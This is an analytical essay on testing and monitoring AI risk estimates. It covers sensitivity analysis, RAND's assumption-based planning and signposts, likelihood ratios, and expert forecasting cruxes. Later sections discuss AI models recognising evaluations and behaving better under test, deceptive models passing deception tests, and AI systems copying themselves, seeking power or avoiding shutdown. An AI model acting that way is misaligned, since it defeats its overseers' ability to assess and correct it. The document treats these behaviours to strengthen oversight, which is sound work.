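Sensitivity analysis means recomputing an estimate with changed inputs or a changed structure to see how much the result moves. The table shows a one-at-a-time analysis, the simplest version. It takes little effort and is easy to read, but it shows only what happens near the author's own values.

A joint analysis changes several inputs together. With all six premises at the low end of their invented ranges, the estimate is 0.2%, and with all six at the high end, it is 43%. Carlsmith did a similar analysis with his own low and high values and got a range of about 1% to 40%. He also repeatedly drew each probability at random from a range, which gave a somewhat narrower spread because the draws rarely all land at the same extreme. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind,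 so he cautioned against putting too much weight on the numbers.

A joint analysis shows how far the estimate can move, but not how much each input contributes. If the third premise rises to 80%, the estimate increases by 5.1 percentage points. If the fifth rises to 70%, it increases by 3.9. Making both changes adds 12.8 points, and the remaining 3.9 come from the two premises rising together.

A Shapley-type analysis, named for Lloyd Shapley's method of sharing a joint venture's gains among its members, divides up this remainder. The analyst makes the changes in every possible order, records how much each one adds, and averages over the orders. The third premise adds 5.1 points if it changes first and 9.0 if it changes second, for an average of 7.1. The fifth adds 3.9 or 7.7, for an average of 5.8. The two averages sum to the full 12.8 points, apart from rounding. Six premises can change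 in 720 orders, but there are only 64 combinations of old and new values, so the analysis takes very little computation.

When the estimate is a simple product, the Shapley figures usually add little to a one-at-a-time table, because both tend to rank the premises in the same order. They are more useful when a model contains thresholds or alternative routes, because an input may then have no effect until another input changes.

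### Correlated premises

All of these methods can give misleading results if the inputs share a source of error. Drouin and colleagues illustrate this with two valves in parallel, where the system fails only if both valves fail to open. The analysts estimate one failure rate from a single data set and use it for both valves, so if the true rate is higher than their estimate, it is higher for both. The average probability of system failure is 6.0 in a million when they account for this, but 2.3 in a million when they treat the two uncertainties as independent, which is too low by a factor of about 2.7.

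The same thing can happen with premises about AI. Suppose an analyst gives the third and fifth premises 40% each, and both depend on how easy it is to detect a power-seeking AI system. Both should be 20% if detection is easy and 60% if it is hard, and the analyst thinks these cases are equally likely. Multiplying 40% by 40% gives a 16% chance that both premises are true. But that chance is 4% if detection is easy and 36% if it is hard, so the correct figure is the average, 20%. With the other four premises unchanged, the overall estimate rises from 5.1% to 6.4%.

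Carlsmith's method could handle this in principle, since each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. In the example, once the third premise has come true, the hard case is three times as likely as the easy one, so the fifth premise should have a probability of 50%. Carlsmith warns that people may struggle to imagine this updating properly, and may therefore treat premises as less correlated than they are.

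One-at-a-time analysis can't detect correlation between inputs because it varies one input while holding the others fixed. Joint and Shapley-type analyses can account for correlation, but only if the analyst notices it and builds it in. Bayesian networks, diagrams of which factors influence which, are one way to build it in, though Jackson and colleagues caution that well-calibrated inputs for them are hard to get from experts.

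Correlation also matters when analysts shorten a list. Reactor models can contain a huge number of failure combinations, so analysts drop those below a minimum frequency. Drouin and colleagues warn that analysts who do this before accounting for correlation may drop combinations that are frequent enough to keep. Someone shortening a list of AI assumptions could make the same mistake by dropping several that look unimportant separately but would probably fail together.

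### Missing routes and spare ones

Changing the inputs also can't reveal a missing route, as the precursor capability example showed. Carlsmith acknowledges that his premises leave out some routes. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives, or systems that lack one of his three properties might still seek power. He therefore treats an estimate based on his premises as a lower bound on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070.

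Even the number of premises is a structural choice. Carlsmith worries that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the overall estimate. He tried a version with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives about 4.6%, close to his six-premise estimate. This is mildly reassuring, but he doubts that the exercise removed much of the bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He adds that using very few premises can hide how many separate things have to happen.

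Drouin and colleagues make a related distinction for reactors. If experts disagree about how often a pump fails, the analyst can change a number, but if they disagree about whether an emergency requires one working pump or two, the analyst has to change the logic of the model. For an AI estimate, changing the logic means building a second version with the disputed step removed, added or rearranged, and comparing the results.

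An assumption can also matter less when other arguments support the same conclusion without it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some critics feared could create a black hole that would consume the Earth. The physicists argued that any such black hole would decay almost at once. They added that even a stable one would probably keep an electric charge, in which case any danger would already have been apparent from similar black holes made by cosmic rays. Even if both claims were wrong, they argued, the long lives of certain dense stars showed that such black holes would grow too slowly to matter. The assumption that black holes decay would have been critical if it had been the only argument, but the other two did not depend on it.

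An AI developer could similarly argue that its model can't help with a cyberattack, and that even if the model could, monitoring would catch the attempt. The estimate then depends less on the assumption about the model's ability, provided that the two arguments don't fail for the same reason. If the same testers used the same methods to produce the evidence for both, the second argument gives much less protection.

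### Elements of change and the planning horizon

An estimate can depend heavily on an assumption that is very unlikely to fail. Every AI forecast assumes that electricity will remain available, for example, but nobody needs to monitor that assumption. To identify the assumptions that could fail, RAND starts with the planning horizon. Dewar and colleagues point out that without a horizon every assumption is vulnerable, because almost anything could change eventually.

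They then look for elements of change, which are events or conditions that differ from today, could plausibly come about within the horizon, and are related to the organisation and its plans. Plausibility and relevance are easy to misjudge. Technical experts in particular tend to underestimate how quickly change can happen, and organisations may dismiss a change as irrelevant to them. Dewar and colleagues say that Swiss watchmakers produced the first digital watch but saw it as a curiosity with little bearing on their trade, and then lost their dominance of the market to the Japanese.

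Planners can find elements of change through trends, historical parallels, simulations, games, expert opinion or gut feeling. Knowing the organisation helps when listing its assumptions, but outsiders may be better at finding elements of change. The main difficulty is getting people to think about what could happen, because analysts naturally try to narrow the future down to their own best guess.

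An assumption can fail in several ways, and planners should record each of them. The US Army long assumed it would have large forces in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list five ways this assumption could have failed: the threat could have vanished, an enemy could have overrun Europe, the Europeans could have asked the Army to leave, American public opinion could have forced a withdrawal, or the United States could have disbanded its army. The threat did vanish, though planners would not have picked that as the most plausible of the five.

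Carlsmith expects testing to reveal most problems. That could prove wrong because AI systems learn to recognise tests and behave better during them, because competition leaves developers too little time for testing, or because developers rely heavily on systems internally before testing them. These failures would look different, so someone watching only for deceptive AI could miss the other two.

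It isn't always obvious which horizon to use for an AI estimate. Carlsmith's question runs to 2070, but a regulator who uses his number to set rules for the next five years needs to know which assumptions could fail, or visibly weaken, in that time. A register should therefore state both the forecast date and the period over which someone will rely on the estimate. An assumption about AI progress in the 2050s may have a large effect on the estimate but give the regulator little to monitor today.

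### The Army 21 Delphi

To find elements of change for the Army 21 project, Dewar and colleagues used a Delphi, a method developed at RAND for collecting a group's opinions without letting one member dominate. Delphis usually aim for consensus, but the researchers wanted this one to produce a wide range of possibilities. To keep participants from extending current trends, they asked each one to imagine waking after 30 years of sleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. Participants could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world, and then had to guess the Army's role and way of fighting.

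The Delphi had three rounds. In the first, participants wrote lists of questions independently. In the second, they saw everyone's questions and wrote a new list of ten. In the third, they ranked their own questions and explained how each related to changes in how the Army would fight. Sixteen people began and 14 finished. All of them worked at RAND, though almost half were serving officers on a fellowship there.

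The results were the questions people asked. People with a limited number of questions ask about things that they think might have changed and that would matter, so nobody asked whether the sun still rose. One question was whether the United States was still acting as the world's policeman, and another was whether there had been breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion or transport.

The researchers then had to match these questions with the 23 assumptions they had found earlier. They had no systematic procedure for this and did it in discussion, which they acknowledge introduced biases. They carried four pairs forward to develop into full imagined worlds:

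| Assumption | Change that could break it |
|---|---|
| The Army will keep a primary role in maintaining global stability | The United States stops acting as the world's policeman, perhaps because the United Nations takes over |
| The United States will have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility | Another country's forces become a threat to the United States or its policies |
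| The Army's concept will cover most of its operations | The Army takes on more missions at home, such as environmental protection |
| American long-range weapons will be effective | There are major breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion or transport |

An AI version would be easy to run. Participants might imagine waking in 2036 and ask whether any government requires a licence to train a large AI system, or whether AI systems now do most AI research. In most surveys of AI experts, participants give probabilities for outcomes the organisers chose. This exercise lets participants choose the topics, which makes it better suited to finding assumptions that the estimators never thought to question. It gives no probabilities, so it would complement a survey rather than replace one. Recruiting from several institutions would fix the main weakness of RAND's sample.

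### Ranking by load and probability of failure

If the list of vulnerable assumptions is still too long, Dewar and colleagues suggest ranking them by risk, which they define roughly as an assumption's importance times the probability that it fails within the horizon. Planners then drop the lowest-ranked ones, as cautiously as they shorten the first list. Dewar and colleagues give the example of the end of the Soviet threat in Europe, which planners would once have been tempted to leave out and which later happened.

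We can measure an assumption's importance by how many percentage points the estimate would move if the assumption failed. Suppose a published estimate is 2%, and it would rise to 40% if assumption X failed and to 4% if assumption Y failed. X has a 5% chance of failing and Y has a 30% chance. Multiplying each change by its probability gives 38 × 0.05 = 1.9 points for X and 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 points for Y, so X comes first even though Y is six times as likely to fail.

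This ranking can understate the importance of an assumption that can fail in either direction. If faster progress would add ten points to an estimate and slower progress would subtract ten, the average change could be zero even though the assumption matters. Scoring the two failures separately is safer.

### Adding the chance of failure to the estimate

The same information can show how much risk a published number leaves out. Let E be the harmful event and A the assumption. The probability of E is the sum of two branches, one in which the assumption holds and one in which it fails:

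P(E) = P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a developer publishes a risk estimate of 2%, which assumes that its tests have drawn out the full ability of its model. If they haven't, the estimate would be 20%. With a 15% chance of that, the total risk is 0.02 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15, or 1.7% + 3.0% = 4.7%. Almost two-thirds of the total comes from the case where the tests fell short, which the published estimate leaves out.

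Ord and colleagues apply this formula to very unlikely catastrophes, but they use A to mean that the whole argument behind an estimate is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

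Ord and colleagues discuss such a flaw in a safety estimate for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. The estimate put the risk of one type of catastrophe below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake, far larger than the estimated risk. The argument did have a gap. It relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be around to observe it if they had. Two researchers noticed and corrected this after the collider had been running for five years.

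Ord and colleagues divide an argument into the background theory, the model built from that theory, and the calculations to judge how likely it is to be flawed. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

"Probing the Improbable" notes that correcting an estimate for the chance that its argument is flawed hardly matters when the estimate is already moderately high. If an argument gives a 10% risk, a 0.1% chance that it is flawed might raise the total to only 10.001%. Most published AI risk probabilities are in this moderate range, but the correction can still be large for them, even for an estimate of 2%. An assumption about AI might easily have a 15% chance of failing, and its failure could multiply the estimate several times over.

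For higher estimates, the correction can also lower the total. If a forecaster gives a 40% risk assuming that AI progress continues at its current pace, and would give 10% if it slowed sharply, a 30% chance of a slowdown reduces the total to 31%. Ord and colleagues could ignore this possibility because their probabilities were so small that nearly any alternative would be higher.

Assumptions often fail partially, but a single failure branch doesn't distinguish between degrees of failure. In the developer's example, the 15% chance of failure might consist of a 10% chance that the tests missed a little, which would make the risk 8%, and a 5% chance that they missed a great deal, which would make it 44%. The total risk is still 4.7%, but the severe case now accounts for nearly half of it. Someone monitoring the tests would then want to know how much the tests missed, not only whether they missed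 something.

Analysts also need to check what the published number already includes. Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise already includes some chance that AI systems will deceive their testers, so adding a separate branch for deception would count that chance twice. Whenever possible, authors should say which assumptions they treated as certain.

### Is the probability of failure just another guess?

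The probability that an assumption fails is itself a guess, and often a worse one than the original estimate. The risk if the assumption does fail may be even harder to estimate, since there may be no model left to calculate it with. Ord and colleagues agree that we usually can't get accurate values, but they argue that crude ones can still change how we should treat a risk.

Crude values can set a lower bound on the total risk. Neither branch can be negative, so the total is at least as large as the failure branch alone. If we are confident that an assumption has at least a 10% chance of failing, and that the risk would then be at least 20%, the total is at least 2%, however small the risk is when the assumption holds.

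Another approach is to work backwards from the decision. Suppose the developer in the example would delay its release if the risk exceeded 3%. The estimate is 2% if the tests worked and 20% if they didn't, so it exceeds 3% when the chance that they didn't work is above about 5.6%, or one in 18. The developer only needs to decide whether it can defend a figure below one in 18. It doesn't need to choose between 10% and 15%, because it would delay in either case.

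Ord and colleagues used the same approach for the Large Hadron Collider. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With a world population of 6.5 billion, the chance of a disaster that the safety argument wrongly ruled out would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the argument had only a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They held that anyone relying on a figure that low should have to argue for it, though they didn't claim to know the true figure.

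Rankings can also be reliable when the numbers are rough. In the earlier example, the estimate would move by 38 points if X failed and by 2 if Y failed, so Y can outrank X only if it is more than 19 times as likely to fail. Since Y's chance of failing can't exceed 100%, X ranks first whenever its chance of failing is above 5.3%, however likely Y is to fail.

These methods are much better for choosing what to watch than for publishing a corrected number. The 4.7% in the developer's example includes two guesses, so quoting it as the real risk would overstate its reliability. When the plausible ranges overlap too much to settle the ranking, the analyst can usually watch both assumptions, since the extra effort is small compared with the consequences of missing a failure.

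## Signposts that show an assumption is failing

After picking the assumptions worth watching, an analyst chooses signposts for them. In his 2002 book, Dewar wants a signpost to show both that an assumption is weakening and that planners or managers need to act. In his dinner example, if the guest turns down the invitation, the host clearly needs a new plan. For AI risk, the action might be to recalculate the estimate and warn the people who rely on it.

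### Clear and hard to fake

Dewar and colleagues want a signpost to be unambiguous and genuine, and they expect ambiguity to be the harder problem. In one of the worlds they imagined for Army 21, the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman. If the UN stepped in to settle a conflict, that would be a genuine sign of the change, because nobody would have a reason to fake it, but it would still be ambiguous. The RAND team thought that even UN intervention in all of the next seven conflicts would not be conclusive. They would count each intervention as corroborating evidence and weigh it against any countervailing instances. Planners then have to judge how many instances, in what mix, would amount to a clear signal.

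Some signs are clear but could be false. An enemy may send misleading messages, a bank robber's gun may be unloaded, and a buyer who calls an offer final may have more money. Dewar and colleagues prefer signposts that are hard to misrepresent but accept that planners can't always find them. If an AI developer announces that its new model is too dangerous to release, the announcement might reflect real caution or be advertising, and outsiders can't test the model to check the claim.

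One event can threaten several assumptions. Signs in 1985 that the Soviet Union was about to break up would have undermined American assumptions about nuclear deterrence, military bases and the future of NATO. An assumption may also need several signposts, either to improve the chances of noticing trouble or because it can fail in several ways. Carlsmith's expectation that testing will reveal most problems, for example, could fail because competition leaves too little time for testing or because models recognise tests. Counting the weeks between the end of training and release could help track the first problem, but that count would not help detect the second.

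Planners can also start monitoring some signposts only after another one is triggered. Comparing how a model behaves in tests and in real use takes a lot of work, so a developer might start doing it only when a model first shows that it can tell the two apart.

Dewar and colleagues warn against watching for things that don't bear on the assumption. Suppose planners imagine an Army that spends most of its time cleaning up environmental disasters, beginning with a nuclear accident. The planners only need to know that an accident is plausible and that the government might ask the Army to help, whereas a nuclear engineer would want to know the signs that a reactor was about to fail.

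Planners should also identify who will monitor each signpost and make sure the monitoring is feasible. Army doctrine writers, for instance, need to know about foreign weapons, but intelligence agencies are better placed to watch for them. For AI risk models, Jackson and colleagues list threat intelligence reports, incident databases and logs of how attackers use AI services as useful sources. Developers usually hold the logs, so an outside forecaster should ask whether the developer will share them before using them as a signpost.

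The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop disagreed on how often to update a risk model. Most thought that updates should be prompted by events such as the release of a much more capable AI model, a new type of attack or the failure of a core assumption. Updating only on fixed dates could leave a risk model out of date when conditions change quickly and waste effort when they don't. A yearly review still seems a sensible fallback, because some assumptions weaken gradually without any such event.

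### Weapons and politics in Army 21

The Army 21 team defined signposts at a three-day workshop, where participants worked through four imagined worlds in which an assumption had failed. Two of the worlds centered on technology and two on politics, and signposts were much easier to define for the technological ones.

In one technological world, other countries had acquired weapons that made American long-range weapons ineffective. The participants could watch for demonstrations of the new technology, for armies putting it into service, and for the spread of ways to defeat stealth and precision guidance. An enemy could misrepresent some of this, but the signs were reasonably clear. They also showed roughly when the weapons would be in use, because weapons take a fairly predictable time to get from demonstration to battlefield.

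Another signpost the participants listed for this world was a war in which American long-range weapons plainly did not work. Such a war would be an unmistakable signpost, but it might come as a surprise, as anti-tank weapons did in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War. Dewar and colleagues concluded that the Army should prepare for this failure without waiting for a warning.

The participants found it harder to identify signposts for the political world in which the Army no longer had a main role in keeping global stability. The UN had recently sent troops to Croatia, but the fighting there was within one country, so the deployment was only weak evidence that the UN was becoming the world's policeman. The participants also considered a badly worsening American economy, violent unrest and a debate about national service, each of which would make it more plausible that the Army would turn to domestic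 work. Despite a concerted effort, they found no single event that would clearly show that this world had arrived. Political changes do sometimes have such an event, and Shell's planners had found one for the Soviet Union by working out which reformers to watch for.

When no single event would be decisive, planners can watch several weak indicators together. Dewar and colleagues repeat an example from the planner Peter Schwartz about a publisher who wants to know whether people are reading more. Rising childhood literacy, new bookshops that survive for three years, and serious books on sale at airports would all suggest that they are, though none would be convincing alone.

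AI assumptions also vary in how clear their signposts are. "No freely downloadable model can do this task" has a clear one, because someone can download a model and try it. "Governments will react strongly to smaller AI accidents" probably doesn't, because a new law might be a strong reaction or an empty gesture, and it may take years to tell which.

### How much a signpost should change the odds

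We can put numbers on how clear a signpost is by estimating how often it would fire if the assumption were failing and how often it would fire if the assumption held. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a signpost fires in 70% of cases where the assumption is failing and in 10% of cases where it holds, so the ratio is 7. If we thought beforehand that there was a 15% chance that the assumption was failing, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

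P(failing | signpost fires) = (0.70 × 0.15) / (0.70 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.85) = 0.105 / 0.19 ≈ 55%

If the starting probability is 2%, the same signpost raises it to only 12.5%. The signpost is just as good, but when failures are this rare, most of its alarms will be false.

| Chance of failure beforehand | If the signpost fires | If it does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 15% | 55% | 5.6% |
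| 40% | 82% | 18% |

The last column matters because, most of the time, signposts do not fire. A signpost that fires in only 35% of failures and 5% of other cases has the same ratio, 7, as the one in the table, so it is equally strong evidence when it fires. But when it does not fire, a 15% chance of failure drops only to 10.8%, compared with 5.6% for the table's signpost.

Planners can also use likelihood ratios to weigh confirming instances against contrary ones. Suppose the UN would step in to 60% of conflicts if it were becoming the world's policeman and 30% if it weren't. Each intervention then doubles the odds that it is becoming one, and each conflict it stays out of multiplies them by 4/7. If it intervenes in three of the next four conflicts, a 15% probability rises to about 45%. If it intervenes in seven out of seven, the probability rises to about 96%.

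That looks much more decisive than RAND's judgment about the seven interventions, but the calculation assumes that each conflict is separate evidence. The UN might have intervened in all seven because one American president preferred to stay out of foreign wars, and the next president could reverse that policy. The 60% and 30% are also guesses. An analyst who thought that the UN would intervene in 45% of conflicts anyway would get a much smaller effect from the same seven events.

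A signpost can justify action even when it is probably a false alarm. In the earlier example, a developer would delay a release if there was more than about a 5.6% chance that its tests had missed the full ability of its model. If the developer's initial estimate of that chance is 2% and the signpost fires, the estimate rises to 12.5%. The tests probably still worked, by odds of seven to one, but the developer should delay because 12.5% is above its threshold.

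### Warning in time

Even a clear signpost is useless for planning if it appears after the last useful moment to act. Dewar and colleagues ask how soon the assumption could fail, how well planners could see the failure coming, and how long a response would take to have an effect. If the warning would come early enough for the response to work, planners can wait for it. Otherwise they should consider acting now, unless they could still respond quickly enough after the failure. In the Army's planning system, a new action could not affect plans less than two years ahead because the budget was already fixed. A signpost that appeared a year before an assumption failed would therefore be too late for any response that needed new money.

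For example, suppose a regulator assumes that AI systems will not be able to carry out a certain type of cyberattack without human help before 2030. It needs three months to confirm that a signpost has fired and 24 months to write and enforce a rule, so the signpost has to fire at least 27 months before the assumption fails for the rule to be in force in time. If it fires only 12 months before, the regulator could still ask companies for emergency measures that take six months. Whether a signpost gives enough warning therefore depends on how long the particular response takes.

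Lead time also changes the likelihood calculation. If a signpost fires in 70% of failures but only half of those warnings come early enough to act on, planners get a useful warning in 35% of failures. Earlier signposts are often more ambiguous because more can still happen between the sign and the failure. Planners can use an early, weak signpost to start small preparations, such as drafting the rule, and wait for a later, stronger one before taking major action.

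### What would change experts' minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested ways of finding events that would change people's estimates of AI risk, which it calls cruxes. Unlike RAND's method, its method asks how an event would change the final probability without first identifying the assumption behind that probability. The two approaches are compatible, since asking people why an event would change their estimate will usually bring out an assumption.

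*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It took place in April and May 2023 and included 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, and the other two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement.

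Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read, argued and looked for questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would change their estimates. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments were not why they had changed their estimates. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs cited the attention policymakers and the public had given to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

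The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics more, and a negative one would reassure the concerned group. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by around 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

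This effect is small, but participants wouldn't necessarily ignore the answer, because the calculation averages over both answers, including the one each person already expects. At least half of each group had some crux that was 5–10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who starts at 1% and has a crux with a 20% chance of happening. The sceptic would move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't. The move to 3.37% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, half as strong as the signpost in the earlier table.

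The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* notes that a single question is unlikely to settle a large disagreement, because the two sides would probably already disagree less if one could. The concerned group's strongest cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, while the sceptics' strongest cruxes were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were weak cruxes for both groups, although they are widely discussed.

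Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. This is a risky signpost, because people watching one another could shift together without any new evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take a peer's change of mind as a sign that surprising information had come to light.

Even the leading crux had an ambiguous criterion, that AI systems could avoid deactivation while operating outside a controlled environment. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong asked whether this meant renting servers from several companies and restarting copies, or breaking into secure private computing clusters. One commenter thought that, for the most advanced models, breaking in was much harder than anything else the question required and would take a team of human engineers. If AI systems met the criterion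 on the first reading but not the second, people could disagree about whether the signpost had been reached.

### Conditional trees

The institute's other study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), started with interviews of 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. The researchers asked them for their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and which plausible events would change it. The resulting diagrams, called conditional trees, branch according to whether each event happens. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, which helped the researchers choose 13 for closer study. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13, while 11 concerned experts each answered three or six of them.

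The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate. If C is the event and U is extinction by 2100, then:

Value of information = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another. For probabilities q and p, it is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). The researchers report the result as a percentage of its maximum, which is what the forecaster would gain by learning whether extinction would happen. A question scores poorly if its answer would barely change the forecast, or if the event would change the forecast a lot but almost certainly won't happen.

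The table shows some of the questions. The risk columns show the factor by which the average forecaster would multiply their extinction estimate if the event happened. The superforecasters' starting estimates averaged 0.25% and the experts' averaged 16.8%.

| Event | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: risk | Experts: chance | Experts: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money, the internet, housing or jobs | 16% | × 13 | 37% | × 1.9 |
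| By 2030, developers or experts conclude that a leading AI system behaved deceptively in a costly incident | 32% | × 3.2 | 66% | × 1.1 |
| By 2030, AI systems buy over $1 million of goods or services a year on their own | 35% | × 1.0 | 54% | × 1.6 |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 38% | × 2.4 | 54% | × 1.4 |
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the world's response does little to reduce the risk | 6% | × 23 | not asked | not asked |
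| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 34% | × 0.8 | 46% | × 1.5 |

In the last row, the same event moved the two groups' risk estimates in opposite directions. The superforecasters' estimate fell, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest this is because they assumed that a world without aligned, highly capable AI probably had no highly capable AI at all. The experts' estimate rose, perhaps because they pictured a world with highly capable AI that nobody had managed to align. A register would need to list these two possibilities as separate events.

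A single answer can also skew the averages. The × 13 in the first row comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their extinction estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That answer scores 25% of the maximum value of information. On average, the others gave the event an 18% chance and would hardly change their estimates. The researchers found no statistically significant differences between the questions in either group, so the order of the ranking is very uncertain.

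The researchers did find that, among questions due by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting websites. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because the same superforecasters had helped choose the study's questions, while the researchers chose the website questions for their popularity. Most of the website questions were also written because people cared about the answers, not to provide an early sign of extinction.

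The experts' most informative question, about aligned AI, scored 14.7% of the maximum, but its answer isn't due until 2070. Their best question for 2030 scored only 1.3%. Waiting until 2070 would leave little time to use the answer before 2100, and perhaps none if the experts' fears are justified.

Seven of the superforecasters also considered every combination of four leading events. If all four happened, they would put the risk at about 11 times their current estimate, and if none did, at about 0.3 times. This directly accounts for signposts that tend to occur together, though even four events give 16 combinations to think through. Between summer 2023 and this survey in early 2024, two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates. McCaslin and colleagues couldn't tell whether news about AI or the exercise itself caused the increases.

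Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration are due to resolve in 2030, so it is too early to judge how people respond to the answers. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened part of the second study to the public. Forecasters can predict the extinction question and four indicators, then say how each indicator would change their extinction forecast. On the narrower question of what might happen if AI sped up AI research, METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reported that significant disagreement remained despite some progress in measuring the relevant abilities.

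### When the benchmark is faulty

Many possible signposts for AI are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, asks models to fix real problems in software projects and runs tests on their solutions. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), an audit OpenAI published in February 2026 examined the 138 problems that models often failed to solve, which made up 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of those problems (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

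Faulty tests in a benchmark make models look weaker than they are, while seeing the problems in training makes them look stronger. If a forecaster's signpost is a model that solves 90% of the problems, faulty tests could keep scores below 90% after the assumption has failed, and training on the problems could push a score past 90% while the assumption still holds.

In the earlier example, the signpost fired in 70% of failures and 10% of other cases. If exposure during training raised the 10% to 35%, a firing would raise the chance of failure from 15% to 26%, instead of to 55%. If faulty tests also cut the 70% to 50%, the chance of failure would rise to only 20%.

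A second signpost helps only if it doesn't have the same fault as the first. Two benchmarks that draw on the same public code could both contain problems that models saw in training, so a different type of evidence is safer. Jackson and colleagues suggest uplift studies, which measure how much better people, such as novice hackers, do at a task with access to an AI model. They also point out that benchmark designers want tests that anyone can repeat under controlled conditions, whereas risk modelers need evidence of what happens when real attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

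Whoever maintains the signposts should also write down in advance what would make them retire a benchmark or task set. They might drop a benchmark if an audit finds that more than 5% of its problems are faulty, if models have seen the answers, or if the best score comes close to the maximum. Tasks can also become too easy to give reliable measurements of the strongest models, as METR said of its own timed tasks in May 2026. Without such a rule, people can push to drop a benchmark, or to keep it too long, depending on whether they like its results. The rule should name who makes the decision and require a review of every estimate that relied on the retired benchmark. Running the old and new benchmarks on the same models for a while would help in choosing an equivalent threshold for the new one.

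### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, which makes it harder to meet RAND's requirement that a signpost be genuine. The model can produce a false signal, much as an enemy can send misleading messages.

Suppose a test for deceptive behaviour catches 70% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If a model has a 15% chance of being deceptive before the test, a pass lowers that chance to 5.6%. Now suppose deceptive models recognise the test half the time and then behave exactly like honest ones. The test catches only 40% of them, and a pass lowers the chance to 10.5%. If they always recognise the test, a pass leaves the chance at 15%. The testers would probably not notice the difference, because the share of all models that pass would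 rise only from 81% to 85.5% if deceptive models recognise the test half the time, and to 90% if they always do.

More capable models will probably be better at recognising tests, so this signpost may become less reliable when people most need it. Jackson and colleagues raise a similar concern about using AI systems in place of human experts to estimate risks, since a system that is more aware of evaluations might give systematically biased answers.

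The remedy is to add signposts that don't depend on how a model behaves in a test. Incident reports and records of real use are possible sources, though harm may already have happened by the time they reveal a problem. An outside group could also design tests that the developer has not seen, so similar ones are less likely to appear in the model's training. If models can reliably distinguish a test from real use, the rule for retiring instruments applies, and the people who maintain the signposts should stop counting passes on that test as evidence of good behaviour. They can still count failures, since it is worrying if a model misbehaves even when it may know it is being watched.

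### When the developer reports on itself

AI developers run many of the tests that could serve as signposts, and they decide what to publish. Jackson and colleagues say that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to understate the risks of their systems. A developer may also exaggerate what a model can do to impress customers or investors. A reader therefore needs to consider which result would benefit the developer before deciding how much weight to give its report.

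Suppose a developer whose model had a dangerous ability would report it 40% of the time, and a developer whose model lacked the ability would mistakenly report it 2% of the time. A report would raise a 15% chance that the model was dangerous to about 78%. If the developer reported nothing, the chance would fall only to about 10%. An admission that costs the developer money is much stronger evidence than silence.

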